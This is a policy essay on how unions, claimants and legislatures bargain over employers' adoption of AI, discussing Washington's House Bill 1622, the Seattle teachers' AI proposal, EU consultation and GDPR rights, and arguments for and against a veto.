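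Union membership is especially low in some office work that AI can do. It was 0.8% in finance, 1.2% in insurance and 1.3% in professional and technical services. Unions represented 4.4% of workers in computer occupations but about 36% in education, training and library work, according to Axios' *Inside the AI protections union workers are winning* (2026). An insurance company that buys the same software as the benefits agency will therefore rarely have a union to notify.

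### Federal employees who lost bargaining rights

The federal labor statute lets the president exclude agencies that mainly do intelligence, investigative or national security work, if bargaining there would be inconsistent with national security. In March 2025 President Trump used this power to exclude all or most of several large departments, including Defense, Justice and Veterans Affairs. A second order in August added others, such as NASA and the National Weather Service. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, estimated that more than 1 million workers stood to lose bargaining rights.

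At an excluded agency, managers no longer have a statutory duty to negotiate over procedures or over arrangements for employees whom AI displaces. The union may also be able to take complaints only to a court. In September 2026, the National Treasury Employees Union argued that a recent FLRA decision confirmed that it had no administrative remedy (Wagner, 2026, *FLRA ruling puts ball back in courts' court on Trump's union EOs*).

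The unions have won several court orders but have had trouble turning them into actual bargaining:

- **Veterans Affairs.** In August 2026 a judge ordered the department to maintain its contracts with AFGE. An appeals panel found that the ruling had gone too far into whether the department was complying with particular contract provisions, as Wagner (2026), in *Appeals court seemingly OKs VA’s contested union contract expiration*, reported in October. On November 20 the judge found that managers had tried to "subvert" her rulings. But her injunction was on hold, and she said she could not modify it because its scope was central to the department's appeal (Wagner (2026), in *Judge*).
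- **Bureau of Prisons.** A court restored union rights in the fall, but at least one prison was still refusing to recognize its local a week later, according to Wagner (2026), in *Bureau of Prisons is the latest agency ordered to reinstate union rights*. By November 30 the bureau had appealed and asked for a hold on the rulings (Wagner (2026), in *Bureau of Prisons appeals rulings blocking termination of union contracts*).
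- **Defense.** Two unions asked for a similar injunction in July, as Wagner (2026), in *Unions ask for injunction restoring collective bargaining at Defense*, reported.

Union statistics do not show this loss. The Economic Policy Institute's *Union membership rose in 2025—including among federal workers* reports that union density in the federal workforce rose from 29.9% to 31.1% that year, the largest increase since 2011. Workers report their own union status in the underlying survey, so a nurse at a veterans' hospital who still pays dues counts as a member even if her employer has canceled the contract. Some employees may have joined because their rights were under threat.

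### Whether a representative speaks for the group

Union members can at least vote on what their union negotiates. TheWrap reports that 91.42% of the votes in the actors' 2026 ratification were in favor, but only 19.25% of members returned a ballot. About 17.6% of those eligible therefore approved the contract and 1.7% rejected it. Had everyone voted, the contract would have failed only if about 60% of the non-voters opposed it. That seems unlikely, because members who are angry about a contract usually have more reason to vote than those who are content.

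The result is weaker evidence of what actors think about the AI terms, because they voted on a single package that also merged two pension plans and raised streaming payments. An actor who thought the rules on synthetic performers were too vague might still have voted yes for the sake of her pension.

American law requires a union to represent everyone in its bargaining unit fairly, including those who have not joined. But people the employer has not yet hired are outside the unit. Suppose ten of the agency's clerks retire each year, and the agency offers to lay nobody off if it can stop replacing them for three years. Every current clerk could sensibly accept, but after three years 30 jobs would be gone. The 30 people who would have filled them are probably young, and workers aged 16 to 24 already have the lowest union membership rate of any age group, at 4.7%.

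A union has some reason to protect future workers, because having fewer members means less money from dues and less bargaining power. The East Coast dockworkers' union insisted on additional jobs in return for accepting new cranes. But a clerk who plans to retire in two years gains little if the union is larger ten years from now.

The interests of staff and service users can conflict more directly. The clerks' leverage comes mainly from delaying the software, which also harms claimants. If the software would cut the wait for a decision from six weeks to three, every 1,000 people who apply during the delay wait a combined 3,000 weeks longer. The agency may settle by paying for retraining, but it owes those applicants nothing. They might still benefit if the talks uncovered a fault that would have caused 40 wrongful refusals.

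Claimants may also want the agency to record how often each clerk wrongly refuses an application, while the clerks object to such monitoring. Keeping the old process isn't always safer for claimants. Amsterdam's welfare recipients opposed the city's software but thought its human caseworkers discriminated too. A union that defends its members' judgment is poorly placed to complain that they discriminate.

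### Stronger bargaining rights

One remedy is to extend union representation to more workers. The Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI*, published on November 30, 2026, recommends measures such as the Protecting the Right to Organize (PRO) Act, which would make it easier to form a union and reach a first contract, and let many contractors bargain as employees. The institute's earlier agenda, *A worker-centered approach to policy in the era of AI*, also supports a bill to expand bargaining rights for public employees. It suggests that Congress clarify workers' right to bargain about AI, and would require employers to disclose their monitoring and automated decision systems.

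These proposals would help clerks in states that ban bargaining and perhaps the freelance interpreters, but claimants would still have no say. Only one item on the agenda covers them, a call for rules against automated staffing decisions that endanger workers, clients or the public. Such rules could protect a patient if a hospital's software scheduled too few nurses. They would not help a claimant whom the benefits agency wrongly refused, and they would give neither the patient nor the claimant a say.

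Congress would also have to act. *Building Toward Sectoral Bargaining* (Rhinehart, 2026) notes that Republicans have repeatedly blocked bills to strengthen labor law. Lynn Rhinehart is a former general counsel of the AFL-CIO, the largest American federation of unions.

### Bargaining and standards for a whole industry

The Roosevelt Institute's *Building Worker Power in an AI Economy*, a brief by Patrick Oakford published on November 12, 2026, considers sectoral bargaining and industry standards boards as ways to give workers more influence over AI. In sectoral bargaining, unions negotiate with many employers at once, and the agreement applies to every workplace in the industry. An industry standards board is a public body of workers, employers and usually officials that recommends or sets rules for the whole industry.

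Either could reduce the competitive pressure to automate, which bargaining at one company leaves in place. If every insurer in a state had to keep people checking refused claims, none could undercut the others by using software instead. Such a rule would also cover the great majority of insurance workers, who have no union.

American unions can already ask employers to bargain as a group, as the film studios do, but employers may refuse. States generally cannot change this for most private employees because the National Labor Relations Act overrides state bargaining laws. Oakford wants Congress to let states make their own laws on multiemployer bargaining over AI and related technologies.

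Two months earlier, Rhinehart had warned about proposals to loosen preemption generally, because preemption also protects unions from hostile states. Republicans fully control more state governments than Democrats do, and more people live in those states. An exception limited to AI would put unions at less risk, and Congress could reduce the risk further by letting states add to federal bargaining rights but not subtract from them. Rhinehart would prefer that federal law require multiemployer bargaining when workers ask for it, unless employers can show that it is impossible.

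States have more freedom with workers whom the Act does not cover. Massachusetts and California have passed laws that let rideshare drivers bargain with all the rideshare companies in the state at once. Under these laws, a union must sign up a set share of drivers, and the state must approve any agreement before it takes effect, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *Sectoral bargaining FAQ*. The Massachusetts union, certified in May 2026, covers 70,000 drivers (Block and Sachs, *Why States Are the Key to the Modern Labor Movement*, 2026). A model state law from Harvard's Center for Labor and a Just Economy (2026) would go further and cover all workers who are not completely free of an employer's control, regardless of their classification in the contract. The agency's interpreters might qualify. Because the Act does not cover public employees, a state could also include the clerks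 without waiting for Congress.

Standards boards reach more people than unions do but represent them less directly. The Economic Policy Institute points out that a governor or another official usually appoints the board's members, and that union members typically do not vote on the standards. A new governor could appoint worker representatives who care little about AI.

These boards could also include people who are not workers, although the usual design gives them no seats. PERI's *Raising Middle-Class Pay and Working Conditions through Sectoral Standards*, from an economic research institute at the University of Massachusetts, proposes boards that would oversee technology use across an industry. A legislature that gave this task to a board for the nursing home industry could reserve seats for residents, who have as much reason as the staff to care whether a sensor replaces a night nurse.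 The residents would be a minority but would see proposals before any home adopted the technology.

### European rights to information and consultation

A 2002 EU directive gives employees' representatives a right to be informed and consulted before decisions that are likely to substantially change how work is organized. Each country chooses whether to apply it to companies with at least 50 employees or to workplaces with at least 20. Employers must consult with the aim of reaching an agreement but may go ahead without one, so these rights are much weaker than those of German works councils. The directive also doesn't cover public offices that have no economic activity, so it would probably leave out the benefits clerks unless national law included them.

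The GDPR, Europe's data protection law, is more useful to claimants because it protects anyone whose personal data an organization uses. Before starting high-risk processing, the organization must assess the effects and, "where appropriate", seek the views of the people concerned or their representatives. This is one of the few general rules that point toward consulting claimants as a group, but the words "where appropriate" make it easy for an agency to avoid doing so.

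The GDPR also gives individuals a right not to be subject to fully automated decisions with significant effects. OnLabor's *Regulating AI in the Employment Relationship in the European Union* (2026) explains that in 2023 the EU's highest court interpreted this right broadly in a case about a bank loan. The decision counted as automated because the credit score effectively determined it, even though bank staff took part. By that reasoning, having a clerk glance at each draft refusal and approve it might not make the process lawful. National law can authorize automated decisions if it provides safeguards, so a public agency might still be able to automate its decisions.

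Contractors have also benefited. In 2021 the Italian data protection authority fined two food delivery companies that used systems to score riders and assign work without explaining them well enough or giving riders enough opportunity to challenge the results. In 2023 an Amsterdam court found that Uber's human review of decisions to deactivate drivers was merely symbolic.

The EU's AI Act, which does not yet fully apply, treats systems that assess eligibility for public benefits, and most AI that carries out an employer's functions, as high-risk. Employers will have to inform workers and their representatives before using high-risk AI at work. People must also be told when such a system helps make decisions about them, and they can ask for an explanation if the result seriously affects them. These rights would cover a job applicant whom software rejects but not someone whose job the software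 made unnecessary, and they include no right to negotiate.

### Unions that bargain for the public

A union can also use its bargaining power to raise the concerns of the people its members serve. The clauses that require journalists to oversee AI-assisted output, for example, protect readers as well as jobs. This approach needs no new law and can give patients or readers the support of an organization that the employer has to deal with.

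Union bargaining on the public's behalf works best when a demand also concerns working conditions, as the clerks' demand for time to check refusals does. Workers want input into how AI shapes their workload, safety, evaluation and pay, according to a blog post quoted in the Roosevelt Institute's *How Organized Workers Are Shaping AI Usage*. The public's concerns do not always overlap with these, and an employer may decline to discuss those that don't. When Chicago's teachers struck in 2019, the city would not put their demand for affordable housing in the contract, but the teachers won school staff to support homeless students.

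The union also chooses which of the public's concerns to raise and which to trade away. The clerks' union could guard against this by inviting claimants to help write its proposals and attend the talks, though it would still sign the contract alone. *Working People Need Standing to Shape the AI Economy*, published in October 2026 by the think tank New America, calls for funding community organizations as well as worker groups so that they can take part where key decisions about AI are made. With such funding, a claimants' group could hire someone to examine the vendor's error rates and could take its own objections to the agency, including objections to what the clerks want. The funding alone would not give the agency a reason to listen.

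## Should affected groups be able to refuse adoption?

A claimants' group with money to hire an expert could tell the benefits agency exactly what is wrong with its software, but the agency could still switch the system on. A veto would let the group prevent that. Whether any affected group should have a veto depends partly on who ought to make such decisions and partly on how people bargain when they can refuse.

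### The argument against a veto

The argument has four premises:

1. The decision to adopt belongs to people who answer to voters or owners.
2. An affected group's legitimate interest is in what the decision does to its members.
3. The two sides can settle those effects without reopening the decision.
4. A group that can refuse will hold out for gains that have nothing to do with the harm.

If all four are true, a duty to bargain over effects gives the group everything it can fairly claim.

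Yale law professors Harry Wellington and Ralph Winter made the classic argument about accountability in *The Limits of Collective Bargaining in Public Employment* (1969). A private-sector union that demands too much risks its members' jobs, because customers will buy elsewhere. Residents usually can't buy public services elsewhere, so when a strike stops one, they press officials to settle quickly. The union then gets more than groups that can only vote and lobby. This reasoning applies at least as well to a veto over software, because strikers lose pay while clerks who refuse a new system still draw their salaries.

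Clyde Summers, another labor law scholar, was more sympathetic to public-sector unions in *Public Employee Bargaining: A Political Perspective* (1974). Taxpayers want lower taxes and service users want more for the money, so both gain when public employees are paid less. A hundred clerks cannot outvote them, and bargaining makes up for that weakness. But this defense covers only subjects, such as wages, on which taxpayers and service users are both opposed to the employees. When an issue divides the public, private talks between a union and officials shut out other people with a stake in it. On this view, the clerks should be able to bargain over quotas and layoffs but not decide whether the agency uses software to look for fraud, because claimants and taxpayers may disagree about that. Summers therefore gives good reasons for strong bargaining rights but not for a union veto over a public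 program.

Private owners have a weaker claim to decide alone. A shareholder who dislikes a decision can sell her shares the same afternoon, while a clerk with fifteen years in one office has much more to lose and cannot spread the risk. A German social plan addresses this by compensating the clerk for her losses without letting her block adoption.

Amsterdam provides a counterexample to the premise about effects. The welfare recipients there objected to the city processing everyone's personal data to catch a few irregularities, and no change in the terms would have resolved that objection. An opponent of vetoes can reply that such an objection should be addressed by a law that protects applicants in every city, not by a power that one advisory council might not use. This reply is persuasive when legislators are likely to act, but people on welfare have reason to doubt that they will.

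Effects are also hard to separate from the decision when a system's main purpose is to cut staff. A guarantee against layoffs could remove three quarters of the agency's savings, and with them most of the reason to buy the software. Bargaining over effects would then come close to bargaining over adoption. But the agency could still choose between dropping the project and offering something cheaper, such as severance or a slower reduction through retirements, whereas under a veto the union would make that choice.

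A union with a veto could hold out for more than its members would lose. On the earlier figures, it could expect $4.45 million, while the system would cost its members only $1.8 million. The union could ask for part of that in pensions or parking. Defenders of the veto can answer that workers deserve a share of the gains from technology, and that the Guidacres problem does not arise because one union can make a deal that 1,000 separate landowners cannot. Both points are fair, but taxpayers would pay for the deal, and claimants would wait for their money while the two sides argued over it.

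Michael Reitz, writing for the Mackinac Center, uses the shipping container to warn against giving unions the power to refuse adoption. He argues that the container prevailed over resistance from dockworkers' unions because it served consumers and the economy. The example shows how much people outside the negotiations could have lost if the unions had successfully refused. It doesn't show that giving workers a say must obstruct technology, since the West Coast union accepted payment in 1960 to give up its restrictive rules, and containers then spread along that coast.

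### The argument for a power to refuse

Supporters of a veto rely on three premises:

1. People have leverage only if they can credibly refuse.
2. Early design choices fix the effects before talks begin.
3. Money cannot make up for some harms.

The British Columbia Institute of Technology rejected its staff's modest AI proposals with almost no consequences for itself, which illustrates why a power to refuse adoption seems necessary. But other groups have obtained concessions without a veto. Pennsylvania's state employees won a binding agreement with a governor who benefited from their union's support, and Californian unions can make an employer wait. Supporters of vetoes can correctly reply that such leverage disappears when the employer needs neither approval nor speed. A group then needs a way to impose consequences on an employer that rejects its proposals. A strike or a lawful delay does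 this without letting the group decide the matter.

The point about design is more convincing. Suppose the agency buys software that shows clerks a draft refusal but not the evidence behind it. By the time the union asks for the evidence, the vendor may charge extra for it or be unable to provide it. The main objection is that this supports earlier talks rather than a veto. Software is also easier to change than a building, and the agency can adjust how often the software flags a case without replacing anything. Supporters of a veto can answer that early talks achieve little if the agency may sign the contract halfway through them. Requiring the agency to finish bargaining before it signs would solve that problem without giving the union a veto.

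Money cannot repair some harms. A claimant who loses her home after her claim is wrongly refused does not get it back when she wins her appeal, and Calabresi and Melamed's liability rule works only if a court can put a reasonable value on the loss. But refusing a system can cause the same kind of harm, since someone may lose her home because the clerks rejected software that would have halved the waiting time. The person who holds the veto may also not be the one at risk. For these reasons, the clerks should not have a general veto, but there is still a reasonable case for letting people refuse particular uses of AI that would mainly harm them.

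### Washington's House Bill 1622

House Bill 1622 in Washington State tested how far legislators would accept the argument about early design. It would have required most state and local employers to bargain over the use of AI itself. The requirement would have covered state employees, whose employers are not currently allowed to bargain over technology.

The first version of the bill, from January 2025, covered any decision to adopt AI or change its use that affected wages, hours or other terms of employment. According to the Washington State Legislature's *House Bill Report HB 1622* (2025), it defined AI in terms of machine learning. The senior Republicans on both House committees that considered the bill voted with the majority to recommend it. The second committee, Appropriations, added a condition that the bill would lapse unless the state budget funded it.

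The sponsor, Representative Lisa Parshley, narrowed the bill on the House floor. Her amendment to *SHB 1622* (Parshley, 2025) limited the duty to AI that affects wages or performance evaluations. It also exempted vendor updates to software already in use, unless they "meaningfully impact" wages or evaluations. The House passed the bill the same day, March 8, by 58 votes to 38. A Senate labor committee recommended it with further amendments, but the Ways and Means Committee took no action on it at a scheduled session on April 8, according to the Washington State Legislature.

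The House Appropriations Committee approved a new version of the bill on January 28, 2026. *AI bargaining bill fails to advance out of the House* (Association of Washington Cities, 2026) reports two main changes. One exempted a technology company's updates even if they affected wages or evaluations. The other broadened the definition of AI to cover machine-based systems that generate predictions, recommendations or decisions. This definition could arguably have included a program that checks eligibility with hand-written rules and learns nothing from data. The full House did not vote on the bill by the February 17 deadline.

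The narrower version that passed the House would probably not have required the benefits agency to bargain over buying AI to draft decisions if pay and evaluations stayed the same. The agency would have had to bargain if managers planned to evaluate clerks against a quota of 30 drafts a day. It was less clear whether job losses would have required bargaining, because laying off a clerk ends her wages, but leaving a post empty after a retirement affects no current employee's wages.

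### The unions' case and the cities' case

The Washington Federation of State Employees' *2026 Legislative Agenda* (2026) argues that the bill would only have moved bargaining from after a decision to before it. Parshley defended the change by noting that the law forbidding state agencies to bargain over technology dates from 2002. She told the state's AI task force that the biggest technology decisions at that time were about which desktop computer, fax machine or phone to buy, the Washington State Standard reports. She also wanted a law that would bind later administrations, unlike the state's six-month notice directive.

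Some of the federation's other arguments are weaker. It says private-sector workers can already bargain over AI, but the courts and the NLRB have not settled how far that right extends to an employer's decision to adopt AI. The federation also cites the federal government as a warning about what happens when protections are not in a statute, but federal employees did have a bargaining statute, and President Trump used an exception in it.

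The cities' association, AWC, opposed the bill from the start. Its *AI decision bargaining bill fails to advance ahead of cutoff deadline* (2025) argues that elected leaders should choose the tools a city uses, and that cities must already bargain over the effects. It also complains that it was unclear which decisions the bill covered, since vendors now put AI into so many products. The association and other public employers suggested advance notice and consultation outside collective bargaining instead, but the House rejected that language.

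Consultation would have let employees be heard earlier than effects bargaining often does, but cities would have had no reason to act on what they heard. The complaint about unclear coverage was more justified, and the amendments only partly addressed it. The exemption for vendor updates meant that cities did not have to negotiate each time a word processor gained a new feature. In its 2026 form, the exemption would also have let a vendor add employee scoring to existing software without bargaining over adoption.

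The two sides also disagreed about cost. The federation said that the main estimate assumed agencies would have to catalogue all the AI they already used, and that a new state policy required this inventory anyway.

### Whether the bill would have created a veto

The Washington State Legislature's bill created decision bargaining. It kept the usual definition of collective bargaining as a good-faith "effort to reach agreement", which obliges neither side to agree. An employer that bargained in good faith to impasse could therefore, in most cases, still have adopted its system. The cities' association misdescribed the bill when it warned repeatedly in February and March 2025 that unions would get a "veto", and again when it switched to the word "dictate" by April.

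The cities had a stronger argument about delay. When a public-sector contract expires in Washington, its terms can stay in force for up to a year while the parties negotiate, and the employer may act alone only after that. If a dispute over the benefits agency's software lasted the full year, the agency would lose $2.4 million in savings. The earlier formula, which includes what the system costs the clerks, gives the union an expected concession of $1.45 million. That is more than three times the value of a four-month delay, but about a third of the $4.45 million a veto would be worth. A dispute about a single system in the middle of a contract would probably be shorter.

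Delay has the same effect as a veto when a project cannot outlast it. For example, a federal grant might expire before the talks end. A library that wants a $600 transcription program will not spend $5,000 negotiating for it. A city that had to bargain over every change to a product would never finish if the vendor changed it every three months and each round of talks took four. The bill exempted updates, which dealt with the last problem, but it did not exempt small purchases or projects with expiring grants.

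Police officers and firefighters were a special case because, in many Washington cities, their unions can take unresolved bargaining subjects to binding arbitration. If adopting AI had become a bargaining subject, an arbitrator might have kept a police department from using a program that the city council had approved. The union still would not have had a veto, but the elected council would have lost the final decision, which the cities objected to.

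The bill's supporters disagreed about whether slowing AI down was a drawback. Parshley said in Washington State House Democrats' *Give workers a voice on new technologies being introduced in their workspaces* that the bill "isn't about stopping AI from being implemented". But according to the cities, some supporters argued that slowing or preventing expensive AI upgrades would save governments money. A union that thinks delay is good in itself has less reason to end it in return for better terms.

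### Seattle's teachers ask for a veto

The Seattle Education Association, which represents about 6,000 school employees, asked for considerably more in its contract talks. *SEA 2026 Artificial Intelligence Proposal #1* (June 25, 2026) would have barred the school district from using or promoting AI that would "eliminate, reduce, or replace" union members' traditional work unless the union agreed in writing beforehand. The proposal had no provision for impasse or arbitration over a refusal, so it would have given the union a veto over a large class of uses. It would also have barred the district from using productivity gains from AI to cut staff or raise workloads.

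The proposal's broad definition of AI included any software that performs tasks typically requiring human intelligence, such as analyzing data or recognizing patterns. A program that grades quizzes and saves each teacher two hours a week reduces traditional work, so the district would have needed the union's permission to offer it, even to teachers who wanted it. The union might have agreed readily, but it could also have withheld permission until the district gave way on class sizes, which is what opponents of vetoes predict.

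The union may not have expected to get all of this. The Seattle Education Association's *Our Bargaining Proposals* (2026) calls its proposals "concepts" meant to guide conversation, although the AI proposal reads like finished contract language.

By August 29 the two sides had reached a tentative agreement on AI. Seattle Public Schools' *SPS/SEA Bargaining Updates* (2026) describes it as "clear guidelines for responsible AI use" that protect privacy and fairness and keep human judgment central. The description doesn't mention union consent, and the district would be unlikely to describe a veto as guidelines, so the union probably gave up its demand for one. The two-sentence summary doesn't show what replaced it. The same list includes a clear example of effects bargaining, an agreement that the district may modernize its time and attendance systems and that the parties will bargain over the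 impact on employees.

AI was therefore no longer under negotiation when the hardest part of the talks began. Members had authorized a strike if there was no deal by September 2, the first day of school. The parties settled late the night before, and both had ratified the three-year contract by September 16 (Wixey, 2026, *Seattle Public Schools and teachers union ratify new contract*). Pay and special education had dominated the last days of talks. As with the British Columbia college, AI does not seem to have been an issue over which the union was willing to hold up a contract.

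The same union won concessions without a veto in a dispute over special education, a subject that mattered more to it. The district wanted to change how it provides these services, and many teachers and families objected. According to Cruickshank (2026), in *Issue 40*, the union says the parties agreed to spend 18 months on research with families and then test a redesign at selected schools in 2028–29. The district will not introduce the changes everywhere during this contract. The district kept its plan but lost control of the pace, and families who had no seat in the negotiations gained a part in the research. The threat of a strike on the first day of school, which the benefits clerks could not lawfully make, was presumably a major reason for this outcome.

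### Refusing only some uses

A narrower right of refusal avoids many of the problems of a general veto. Under other parts of the Seattle proposal, for example, the district could never use AI to evaluate or discipline an employee, require a teacher to use it when teaching a class or small group, or give an AI system her personnel or health records. Each of these uses mainly affects the person who could refuse it, and the district could still adopt AI for other purposes.

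Limiting the right to refuse also limits what a union can charge for waiving it. Suppose scoring the clerks is worth $5,000 a month to the benefits agency, or $180,000 over 36 months. The agency would never pay more than that for permission, and it could start using the rest of the system immediately.

It is hard to decide where a use begins and ends. If the software records how many drafts each clerk corrects so that managers can plan staffing, a manager may remember the figures at the next evaluation. A complete ban on using the software's records for discipline can also protect bad practice. Software that detects a clerk who keeps refusing people with foreign names might help claimants, but under the ban the agency could not discipline her on that evidence. If the rule instead barred discipline based on a score alone, managers could investigate the pattern themselves.

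Claimants could also have a narrow right, such as the right to have a person decide their case. That right would need a limit on waiting times, or the agency could discourage people from using it by making them wait too long for a decision.

### Pilots that can end

The parties can agree to a pilot instead of a permanent yes or no. The benefits agency and the union could try the software in one office for three months, after agreeing on which results would end the trial. Because neither side yet knows how the software will perform, the agency has less reason to choose a lenient standard than it would after spending a year on the project. The stopping rule is a form of refusal agreed in advance, and it depends on the software's performance rather than the union's preferences at the time.

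The pilot must be large enough to tell a good system from a bad one. Suppose the clerks get 5% of applications wrong, and the parties agree to stop if auditors find errors in more than 7% of the software's decisions. If the auditors check 100 cases, software as accurate as the clerks would fail about 13% of the time, and software with an 8% error rate would pass nearly half the time. If they check 1,000 cases, the equally accurate software would almost never fail, and the worse software would pass only about 13% of the time. Testing whether the software treats particular groups fairly requires more cases. Amsterdam called its analysis of bias inconclusive even with nearly 1,600 applications.

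Amsterdam's alderman ended that pilot at his own discretion, and a different alderman might have continued it. In the Seattle special education deal, the parties will "monitor" and "adjust" before making final recommendations, but the published outline specifies no result that would stop the redesign. Without a stopping rule, a pilot can become the first stage of deployment, because the office has already reorganized its work and no one wants to change it back.

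A stopping rule also covers only what the parties thought to measure. It would not have satisfied the Amsterdam recipients who objected to the use of personal data in principle. It also doesn't help much when the worst effects appear late, such as layoffs eighteen months after a successful trial.

### Talks that reopen when the system changes

Reopening talks can address those later effects. The Seattle union asked for notice of significant software updates with foreseeable effects on terms of employment, and House Bill 1622 originally required bargaining over changes in the use of AI as well as its adoption. The cities' complaint about constant updates applies here too, but a contract could answer it by tying new talks to what the system does rather than to its version number. The benefits agency would have to reopen talks if the software began to handle disputed refusals, if managers started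 using its records in evaluations, or if the daily quota rose. It would not have to reopen them to install a faster version that did none of these things.

Reopening gives the clerks little leverage if the agency can run the new feature during the talks. If the feature must stay off until the parties agree or 60 days pass, the union can offer an earlier start in exchange for concessions, and the agency knows it will wait at most 60 days.
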